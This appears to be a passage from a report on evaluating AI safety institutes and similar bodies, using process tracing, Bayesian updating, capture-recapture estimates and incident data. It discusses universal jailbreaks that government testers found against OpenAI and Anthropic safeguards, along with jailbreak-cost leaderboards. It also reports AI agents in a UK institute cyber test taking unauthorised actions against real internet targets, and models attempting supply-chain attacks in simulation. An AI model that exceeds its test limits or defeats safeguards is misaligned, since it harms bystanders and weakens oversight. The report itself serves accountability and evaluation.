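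Even a perfect adoption record would not show that the advice was good. FSOC has used its formal power to recommend new rules to a regulator only once, in 2012, when it proposed reforms to money market funds, where investors park cash for short periods. The Securities and Exchange Commission considered the proposal and adopted reforms in 2014, so FSOC could claim a success rate of 100%. But in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, big investors pulled about 30% of the money out of one type of money market fund in two weeks, and GAO concluded that the reforms had not prevented runs. The Commission's rules differed from FSOC's proposal, and the runs might have been worse without them. Still, it took a real shock to show that adoption had not solved the problem. The NTSB has a similar gap in its evidence. It stated in 2008 that it did not conduct formal studies of the costs and benefits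 of its recommendations.

### Reviews of public AI bodies

The most critical official review of a public AI body so far concerns the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national research institute for AI and data science. Unlike the AI Security Institute, it does not test new models for government. The institute's funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), summarises the midterm review in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The reviewers found clear evidence of scientific excellence but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". They wanted the institute to have a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, to choose its projects more openly and to bring back external scientific scrutiny.

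They also recommended a framework for measuring value for money, which suggests that the institute and its funders had not agreed on one before the review found its value for money unsatisfactory. UKRI asked for a plan and a set of "critical success factors" by September 2026, for independent assessment afterwards. Agreeing on these when the funding began would have been fairer, because the institute's staff could have worked towards them and reviewers could have judged the results against a fixed standard.

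No funder outside the department has similar power over the AI Security Institute, but an outside researcher has assessed it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six arrangements for governing AI on six dimensions from political theory, using the grades strong, adequate, strained and failing.

| Dimension | Question | UK institute's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Do the people affected get reasons they could reasonably accept? | Strained |
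| Accountability | Must someone disclose and justify their conduct, and face consequences? | Adequate |
| Corrigibility | Can an outside body correct or halt the AI system? | Failing |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected contest decisions? | Strained |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the right level? | Adequate |
| Institutional resilience | Could the arrangement survive shocks? | Strained |

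The institute's grade is "failing" because ministers and Parliament have not given it legal powers over developers. Its staff could not improve the grade by testing better, but the grade might improve if Britain's cyber security bill passes with the inspection powers that Smith reported.

The "adequate" grade for accountability is harder to defend. Rost bases it on the institute's published reports, free software and parliamentary scrutiny, which make the institute fairly open. But Rost's definition of accountability also requires that someone can impose consequences on the party under scrutiny, and Rost notes that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when developers refuse access. Another rater might well choose "strained". Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgements and recommends repeating the exercise with several raters. Like an audit, the exercise tests the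 institution's design but doesn't measure its effect on risk.

AI councils have had even less scrutiny. The EU's AI Act provides for three advisory or coordinating bodies: an AI Board, a Scientific Panel and an Advisory Forum. Rost rates the Act's arrangements as a whole "strained" on accountability and "adequate" on corrigibility, but does not assess the three bodies' advice. There was little to assess, because most institutions under the Act, including many national authorities, were not yet operating in early 2026. This would be a good time to agree on how to score the three bodies' recommendations, before any of them has a record to defend.

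The National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament, carries out performance audits in Britain. On 24 November 2026, the NAO's *Science and innovation* page listed no performance audit of the AI Security Institute among its recent or planned work. The NAO had audited the accounts of the institute's parent department in July, but a financial audit checks only whether the accounts are right. The NAO's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) is a factual guide that shows where the institute sits in the department. The British listing doesn't show whether GAO has audited the US centre or the European Court of Auditors has audited the EU AI Office.

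The NAO may have looked elsewhere because the institute is small. The institute's £66 million a year is about 2% of what the core department spent in 2024–25. But the NAO has a legal right to see the department's papers, so it could answer questions that outsiders cannot. It could compare the dates of the institute's reports with the dates on which developers released their models, and check whether staff followed up on serious flaws. It has no such right to see developers' files, which would contain any evidence that a company's own engineers had found a flaw before the institute did.

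## Tracing single findings to fixes and decisions

Even without a developer's files, an evaluator can use public evidence to reconstruct who knew about the flaw behind a single repair, when they knew and what they did. Two methods for this, contribution analysis and process tracing, are used to judge whether an institution caused a particular change. Neither needs a comparison group, so both suit institutes with only a few well-documented cases.

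### Building a causal story and attacking it

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator of public programmes, developed *contribution analysis* around 2000 for programmes that are only one of several influences on a result. The evaluator starts from the logic model, collects evidence for each step and writes an account of how the programme contributed. The evaluator then looks for weak points, such as steps with little evidence or other causes that could explain the result, and gathers more evidence on them to revise the account. The analysis produces a reasoned claim that the programme made a difference alongside other influences, but no estimate of how large the difference was.

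When a safeguard has been repaired, the evaluator would check each step from the test to the repair and then examine other explanations for the repair. The developer's own testers may have found the flaw, an outside researcher may have reported it, or a planned update may have removed it by chance. Public accounts of AI safety institutes usually describe the testing and the repair but omit these other explanations.

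*Process tracing*, a method from political science, helps evaluators decide how much each piece of evidence should count. One of its tests, the *hoop test*, checks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. For example, if an institute's report caused a repair, the developer must have received the report before its engineers started work. An evaluator who learns that they started a week earlier can drop the claim. But the right order of dates proves little, since the developer may have planned the repair all along.

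Other evidence would be very unlikely to exist if the claim were false, such as an entry in the developer's log that assigns an engineer to "the flaw the institute reported on Tuesday". Such a *smoking gun* nearly proves the claim, but its absence is much weaker evidence against it, because engineers often fix things without recording who reported the problem.

### How far one piece of evidence should move an evaluator

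Bayes' rule turns these judgements into numbers. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 0.5 chance that an institute caused a fix, and then learns that the developer checked the fix against the institute's own test cases. The evaluator judges that this would happen with a chance of 0.8 if the institute caused the fix and 0.2 if it did not. The updated chance is

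(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, here 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. A sceptic who started at 0.2 would end at 0.5 after seeing the same evidence. The table starts from 0.5 each time and shows how the tests differ.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the institute caused the fix | Chance if it did not | Updated chance if the evaluator finds it | Updated chance if it is missing |
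| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The report arrived before work on the fix began (hoop test) | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| The developer's log credits the report (smoking gun) | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| The developer used the institute's test cases | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A minister praises the institute | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A minister would probably praise the institute either way, so the praise changes nothing.

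Pieces of evidence count separately only if they come from separate sources. Three independent pieces, each with a ratio of 4, would raise the chance from 0.5 to 0.98. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about flaws that government testers had found and the changes that followed. NIST, the American testers' parent agency, then credited them with "concrete security improvements" in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), and the UK testers welcomed the posts in the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. But both government pages rely on the companies' posts for details of the improvements. Each fix therefore has only one account, which the others endorse, and an evaluator who started at 0.5 should stay near 0.8.

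A log entry crediting the institute is excellent evidence that its report triggered the fix, but not that the fix would never have happened without the report. Evidence on that has to come from the developer's own testing.

### Four cases from OpenAI and Anthropic

The timeline from finding to fix is clearest for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. In July 2025 the US centre worked with OpenAI to test the product's security. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers found two weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session and act as that user on other websites. The attack they demonstrated worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the testers reporting it.

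The report almost certainly triggered OpenAI's fix, which came the next day. If the engineers would otherwise have made the same repair at some point in the next 100 working days, with each day equally likely, the chance of it falling on the day after the report would be 1%.

OpenAI probably would not have found the problem soon on its own. It had tested the product before release and missed both weaknesses, which it describes as novel. Even the government testers first thought that an attacker could not use them, and saw the danger only after combining methods from conventional computer security with methods for attacking AI. But they used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search, and other researchers could have done the same. The centre's testers found the problem in a version that OpenAI had already released, so they did not prevent the public's exposure entirely, but they probably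 shortened it by an unknown number of days.

The UK institute's work with OpenAI on biological misuse was larger and is harder to judge. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute's testers looked for *universal jailbreaks*, meaning single methods that get past a model's safeguards on almost any request, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says some of them led to engineering fixes to the product, fixes to how it enforced its policies, and further training for the classifiers that detect dangerous content. It doesn't say how many led to a lasting repair. The institute thinks the safeguards as a whole became substantially stronger.

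Here the testers had help that no real attacker would have: they could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, they knew how the safeguards worked, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI notes that malicious users would have found some of the failures much harder to discover. Other outsiders would therefore have been less likely to report those flaws, which suggests that the fixes depended more on the institute. But attackers would also have been less likely to use the flaws, so each repair prevented less harm, and an evaluator who ignores this will overrate the institute's work.

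OpenAI's own staff had the same inside knowledge, and its other safeguard testing took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns, so OpenAI would probably have found some of the dozen flaws without the institute. The institute has the strongest claim to credit for flaws that took both biological expertise and skill in attacking AI systems to find, a combination its team had and few others do. OpenAI could check this by comparing the institute's reports with the flaws its other testers had already logged.

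US and UK government testers examined several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate systems that detect attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it patched some weaknesses and improved its detection of others, but that one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. It does not say which of the two institutes found the jailbreak.

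This finding is encouraging because Anthropic made a large change, whereas the study of American cities suggested that organisations adopt small changes to existing routines and neglect larger ones. Anthropic says the discovery prompted the change, but a company that had already planned a redesign might say the same out of politeness to a government partner. A dated engineering plan would settle the question. If the plan was written before the report arrived, the report at most brought the redesign forward.

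Anthropic might well have found the simpler weaknesses without government help, since it also pays members of the public to report flaws and says that these programmes produce many varied reports. It credits specialist teams with finding complex attacks that require deep technical knowledge. The jailbreak that led to the redesign fits that description better than the weaknesses Anthropic simply patched, so the institutes are more likely to have sped up the redesign than the patches.

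In April 2026 the UK institute tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. Developing it took six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI's system card, which reports the model's safety tests, the company then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave the institute for the final check had a configuration problem, so the testers could not verify that the updates worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the same from the institute's side.

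OpenAI clearly responded to the report, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that it closed the gap. Other outside testers were examining the same safeguards for OpenAI, and the final version blocked every serious jailbreak of theirs that OpenAI had verified, but this doesn't show that it blocked the institute's. It is fairly likely that one of those testers would have found a comparable weakness without the institute, since an expert needed only six hours to find this one.

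Developers' own searches are also growing. For a later model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. A flaw that only a government team would have found in 2025 might turn up in the developer's own automated search a year later. An evaluator should therefore estimate additionality again for each new model.

Ministers have described this work more broadly than the companies have. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told Parliament that the institute had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers had addressed before release. His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives no number or example. A December 2025 government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also credits the institute with helping companies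 fix flaws before wide use, but acknowledges that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. The companies' accounts support a more modest claim, since Anthropic writes that government testers found flaws both before and after deployment, and OpenAI's work with the UK institute was not tied to any single launch.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

Influence on government is harder to trace than a repair, because ministers listen to many people. On 29 November 2026, the UK institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for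 much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs. The government published it that afternoon. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and four principles for an international agreement that Britain hopes to reach while it leads the G20 in 2027. The principles are human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

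The letter passes one demanding test, because Burnham quoted it at length. No one can doubt that he read it and used it in making his case. Whether it changed what he decided is a separate matter, and the timing counts against that. Engineers can repair a filter in a day, but a Prime Minister rarely sets up a Cabinet committee and settles four principles for an international agreement overnight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an announcement one day after the letter had a chance of 0.1 if the letter caused the decisions and 0.5 if officials had prepared them already. An evaluator who started at 0.5 would then put the chance that the letter caused them at

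(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17

There is also direct evidence of preparation. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), Burnham recalls promising in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and says he took considerable advice before speaking. He attributes the announcement to the AI Security Institute and to conversations with AI companies and other leaders.

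Others had been pushing in the same direction. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. Byrne points out that the four principles echo many of those in a report by MPs two weeks earlier. A cyber attack also forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline in the week before the announcement, and Burnham told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted it.

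The institute may still have had a large influence in other ways. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She was already the Prime Minister's AI adviser in December 2025, under Burnham's predecessor. An adviser in that position can shape a policy months before anyone writes a formal letter about it. A reasonable contribution claim is that the institute was one of several causes of the government's change of position, and that the letter gave Burnham authoritative words for a decision he had largely made.

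Drafts of the four principles from before 29 November would test this. If they closely match the final version, the letter had little effect on the content. If the principle on human control appears only in later drafts, the case that the letter influenced the content becomes much stronger. An evaluator would also need the letter itself, because secondhand accounts can leave it unclear who said what. The Straits Times attributes to the letter the claim that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this after he has stopped quoting the letter.

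None of the announcements has lowered the risk of harm yet. The government has created a committee and stated some aims, and an evaluator could check in a year whether developers are doing anything differently.

### When a test causes harm

The same methods apply when an institute's work goes wrong. On 28 July 2026 the UK institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AI agents under test had been acting on the open internet against real people and organisations. The institute had disclosed the incident by 6 August, when Dunton (2026) reported it in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

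The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test that its staff ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the actions were part of one connected line of activity, so the rates are a poor guide to how often these models would behave this way elsewhere.

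The institute found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm, although some had limited effects outside the test. The most serious attempt targeted a public software project, and one of its maintainers stopped it. The institute worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It acknowledges that in several cases the attempts nearly succeeded, and that stopping them depended on people being alert.

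The institute's role is much easier to establish here than in any of the repairs, because these 19 actions would not have happened without its test. Its staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, a configuration that the public cannot use. They had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and errors in the instructions led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its limits. The institute also admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. The agents' behaviour was also a cause, since some went outside the limits even with correct instructions.

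In response, the institute announced tighter network controls, a rule that staff must justify internet access for each test, monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It also began auditing past tests for similar behaviour and planned an independent review with METR. A list of reforms is an output, so an evaluator should look for later tests that use them. In an encouraging example from September, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested whether that model would also take unauthorised actions, using a fully simulated environment so that nothing could reach a real target (AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026)). GPT-6 Astra took such actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

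An evaluation should subtract harm of this kind from the benefits of testing, and it should count the harm that could easily have happened as well as the harm that did. Suppose that an institute's repairs in one year prevent an expected £10 million of damage. One of its tests then goes wrong, costs £0.5 million to clean up and had a 2% chance of causing £100 million of damage. These figures are invented. The expected cost of the incident is

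£0.5 million + 0.02 × £100 million = £2.5 million

and the net benefit for the year is £7.5 million. Counting only the clean-up would give £9.5 million. Institutes already take credit for preventing attacks that might never have occurred, because most of the flaws they report are ones that no attacker has used. Leaving out near misses would apply a more generous rule to their failures than to their successes.

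The burden also falls on people who never agreed to take part, such as the volunteers who maintain public software, and the institute's accounts will not include their time. The pause after the incident also delayed testing.

The incident also had some value. The institute argues that it exists to uncover exactly this sort of behaviour, and developers and other testers could learn from its disclosure. How much credit the institute deserves again depends on what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents at around the same time, so the world would have learned of the danger anyway. The September simulation also suggests that testers can study the behaviour without putting anyone at risk, although they may not have known what to simulate before July.

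### Who chooses the cases

All four accounts of repairs come from the companies that made the repairs, and neither the companies nor the institutes have much reason to publish a report that a company ignored. The US centre may also face political pressure over what it publishes. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that, as of November 2026, the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

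Suppose two hypothetical institutes have each made 50 findings. At one, 5 of them led to repairs that would not have happened otherwise, and at the other, 40 did. Either institute could publish four impressive cases. If both were certain to do so, those cases would give no reason to think one institute is better than the other, because they would be equally likely to appear either way. The cases that real institutes have published do show that government testers can find serious flaws and that companies sometimes act on them quickly, both of which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted before 2025.

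Statements that embarrass the organisation making them deserve more weight. OpenAI had little to gain from writing that the UK institute could not verify the final safeguards for GPT-5.5, and is unlikely to have written it if it were false. The same is true of the institute's admission that it failed to reconsider internet access in time. But an organisation can disclose one failure and keep quiet about another, and outsiders often cannot tell. Byrne complained to the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in a recent outside evaluation of its use of AI.

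A better procedure is to let an outsider draw cases at random from the institute's full list of findings and trace each one. The outsider would ask the institute and the developer separately when each learned of the flaw, what changed, and whether anyone else had reported it. The sample can be small. If none of ten randomly chosen findings had led to a repair that would not have happened otherwise, the outsider could be about 95% confident that fewer than 26% of all the findings had done so. Ten successes chosen by a press office would show only that the list contained at least ten successes, not what share of the findings led to such repairs.

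## Measuring the risk itself

Tracing a random sample of findings can show how many repairs an institute caused, but a repair matters only if it makes harm less likely. The most direct evidence would be the number of AI catastrophes with and without the institute, but catastrophes are so rare that gathering enough data would take centuries.

### What a quiet decade is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year without an institute, and that an institute that works would halve it to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about e^−0.2 = 0.82 if the institute makes no difference and e^−0.1 = 0.90 if it works. The ratio between them is

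0.90 ÷ 0.82 = 1.1

An evaluator who gave the institute a 50% chance of working would therefore raise that estimate only to 52.5% after a quiet decade. It would take about 300 quiet years to match the evidence from the log entry in the earlier process-tracing example, which had a likelihood ratio of 20.

A catastrophe would also be weaker evidence than most people would assume. In any given year, one is twice as likely if the institute makes no difference as it is if the institute works. Seeing one would therefore lower the same evaluator's confidence that the institute works from 50% to 33%, which is a meaningful drop but far from proof of failure.

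Statisticians use the *rule of three* for events that have not happened yet. After n years without an event, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3 ÷ n, because at that rate the chance of seeing nothing for n years is e^−3, or 5%. The UK institute is three years old, so the absence of a catastrophe since it was founded rules out only rates above about one a year. Ten years without one would lower the limit to 0.3 a year, and reaching 0.01 would take 300 years. Adding up the years of institutes in other countries would not help, because they cover the same period of world history. The limit also applies only to the risk that remains with the institutes in place, so it does not show how much risk they removed.

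Evaluators therefore need a *risk indicator*, a measurable quantity that they expect to rise and fall with the risk of harm before any harm occurs. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares catastrophic risk to a defendant's risk of reoffending, which no one can observe but which statisticians estimate from things like criminal history. A good indicator must be valid (it reflects the risk in question) and reliable (different evaluators would get the same result). Most available indicators have more trouble with validity than with reliability.

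### The effort needed to defeat a safeguard

The indicator closest to an institute's daily work is the time an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI staff tested each one for a universal jailbreak that would make it answer requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the earlier system, because an attack that was already public still worked. The later system required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. AISI attributes such progress to companies' investment in defences. Case tracing would be needed to tell whether AISI's own findings caused any of it.

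The 40-fold difference comes from only two systems, which the institute does not name. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team (the staff who play the attacker), shows how much the choice of systems matters. Recent models from different companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak in some cases and 5 hours in others, a 10-fold gap at a single point in time. Within one model, the gap between topics was 30-fold, with jailbreaks taking about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. If the two systems in the December comparison came from different companies, part of the 40-fold difference may have nothing to do with progress over six months.

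The same report says that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. As of May 2026, it was still finding serious flaws in every system, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Better safeguards have slowed AISI's experts but not stopped them. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its staff, and it warns that a model answering a question doesn't show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it.

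The newer results do not form a series. The last two rows below come from OpenAI's reports on its own models, and the more recent report is the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Kind of misuse | Time to a universal jailbreak | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier system in the December 2025 report | Biological | 10 minutes | A public attack still worked |
| System released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours | The institute's staff had to develop a new attack |
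| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | About 6 hours | The institute's staff tested it |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often "within hours", in every round | The institute's staff could see the monitor's reasoning and how it labelled each message |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Anything OpenAI's policies block | None that met OpenAI's criteria | Four private teams tested it |

The results in the third column are not directly comparable, so they don't show that safeguards improved enormously, slipped a little and then became unbeatable. The kind of misuse changes after the second row, the testers of GPT-5.6 had information that a real attacker would lack, and the last row has different testers and a different standard. OpenAI counted a jailbreak of Astra only if it got the model to do more of what the policies forbid, and it then checked how much of the model's ability survived. OpenAI's own searches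 did find further jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, which the company says it then mitigated.

A fair comparison has to keep these conditions the same. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) comes closer to doing so. The non-profit ran the same automated toolkit against four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one method that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 to cover every field and $24 for cyber attacks. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. The toolkit found no such method for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

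The two July results for GPT-5.6 are probably both right, even though the UK institute broke its cyber safeguards in hours and the toolkit could not break them at all. The toolkit recombines known techniques, as an attacker with little skill might, while the institute's experts had inside information. By launch, OpenAI had also worked to block the particular jailbreaks that the institute reported, though the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. An evaluator who uses this indicator has to say which attacker it describes, because FAR.AI found that, for some models, real expertise increased the number of working jailbreaks about tenfold.

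For harm that any capable model could assist, the lowest cost of breaking a model is a better guide to public risk than the average. If the bounds are treated as exact prices, the average cost of breaking the four models is about $7,000. Doubling the cost for the two hardest to break would raise the average to about $14,000, but an attacker could still break Grok 4.5 for $58. The lowest cost would be a poor guide if the weakly defended model were much less capable, so the comparison should include only models that could really help with the attack.

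Once a measurement becomes a public ranking, companies have a reason to train for it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found this problem across AI evaluation, where safety scores can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping some attacks secret. FAR.AI holds some back, and half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests of Astra came from an automated attacker that the company had not used in training. If a model resisted 95% of the public attacks but only 70% of equally difficult secret ones (invented figures), about a quarter of its public score would come from familiarity with the attacks.

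### Estimating the flaws nobody found

The time to the first jailbreak doesn't show how many flaws remain when the testers stop. The marked-fish method can estimate this from the lists of two separate teams. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team has found 60% of the second team's flaws (12 of 20), so the estimated total is

30 ÷ 0.6 = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

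Together the teams have found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 flaws, which leaves about 12 that nobody has found. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 38 to about 61.

The method assumes independence, meaning that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than one it missed. Flaws that are easy for both teams to find break this assumption and can make the estimate much too low. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, of which 20 are easy and 80 are hard, and each team has a 90% chance of finding an easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. On average, each team finds 18 easy flaws and 8 hard ones, 26 in all, and about 17 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 26 × 26 ÷ 17 = 40. The teams would believe that about 5 flaws remained when the real number was 65, and nearly all of the 65 would be hard ones that a determined attacker might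 look for.

The estimate will instead be too high if the teams divide the work. When one concentrates on biology and the other on cyber attacks, few flaws can appear on both lists. With 4 in common instead of 12, the estimate would rise from 50 to 150.

Institutes already test models together, but not yet in a way that suits this method. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI agents by nine members of the international network. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the members used a common set of tasks and tools, Singapore ran the main tests, and the others helped to judge the results. That was sensible because the exercise was meant to compare methods, but nine institutes that share one set of tasks will all miss the flaws those tasks don't reveal. To estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered, two of the institutes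 would have to choose their own attacks.

Repeated rounds by a single team offer a rougher check. If testers find 12 flaws, the developer fixes them, and equally long searches then find 6 and 3, new flaws are running out and the total is probably near 24. If every round finds 12, they aren't running out. The UK institute's work on GPT-5.6 looks more like the second case, since it found universal jailbreaks in every round, though OpenAI doesn't say how many it found in each. When new flaws keep appearing, any estimated total covers only the flaws these testers could find with these methods.

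### Incidents and near misses

Incident databases have the advantage of recording actual harm. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and news reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). According to AI News, the OECD's monitor, which uses a broader, automated search, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its peak month. That is more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, so the totals depend heavily on the search method.

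The 55% rise in the first database is no easier to interpret. TIME notes that it partly reflects more media coverage. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also notes that the database's editors keep adding incidents to past years. The starting figure can therefore change.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a harm and a database entry. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as the cause, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. Multiplying the chances of passing each filter gives the chance that an incident reaches the database. If an incident had a 70% chance of passing each one, 12% of incidents would reach the database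 (0.7^6). If each chance rose to 80%, 26% would, so the number of recorded incidents would more than double even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

An evaluator can allow for this by calculating a range. Suppose, for illustration, that the database captures between 10% and 20% of incidents in any year. The true number would then be between 1,165 and 2,330 for 2024 and between 1,810 and 3,620 for 2025. These ranges overlap, so the number of incidents could have fallen by a fifth while the number recorded rose by half. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a more formal version of this calculation.

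A successful institute may increase the number of incidents recorded in databases by teaching companies to recognise and report them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that companies that invest more in detection also find more violations. But the paper suggests that underreporting is probably the larger bias overall, because journalists lose interest as AI failures become routine. The bias can therefore run in either direction, and it may change over time.

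The databases also collect the wrong incidents for this purpose. The entries that TIME describes as rising steadily include deepfake scams and delusions encouraged by chatbots, whereas the UK institute works mainly on weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. According to the framework, the databases are likely to include sudden, dramatic, English-language cases with vocal victims, and governments may suppress reports connected with terrorism. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that the databases overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched public posts on X for misbehaviour by AI systems themselves and concluded that the true rate was almost certainly higher than its data suggested. Only developers' internal monitoring could show how much higher the rate is.

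Compulsory reporting should eventually produce better data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains. The number of reported incidents will probably jump when such rules take effect, and evaluators should start a new data series at that point instead of treating the jump as a rise in harm.

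Near misses, in which something goes wrong but causes little or no damage, are more frequent than disasters, so evaluators have more to count. Aviation has long had a confidential system through which crews can report them. For AI, the most useful reports include a denominator. In the UK institute's account of its own incident, for example, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. If the institute repeated the test with new controls and saw no such actions in another 122 runs, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their rate at 3 ÷ 122 = 2.5%. Although a count of zero proves almost nothing about the risk of catastrophes, here it would be good evidence of improvement, provided that the models, the task and the level of internet access stayed comparable and the runs did not influence one another.

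The same record could mislead without the denominator. After the incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During the pause, a bare count would have shown no incidents in those tests because nobody was running them, even though the new controls had not yet been tried on any agent.

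### Ratings of company practice

Another approach is to rate companies on what they do about safety. Ratings are quick to produce and cover the organisations that an institute is trying to influence. But most measure what a company discloses, because that is what outsiders can see.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 to 40, according to Shadow AI Watch, a website that summarised Stanford's 2026 report. In roughly the same period, the UK institute found that the best safeguards had become much harder to defeat. These findings are compatible because a company can strengthen its safeguards while publishing less about them. The average can also change because the index has added companies or changed its questions, so an evaluator should track the same companies on the same questions.

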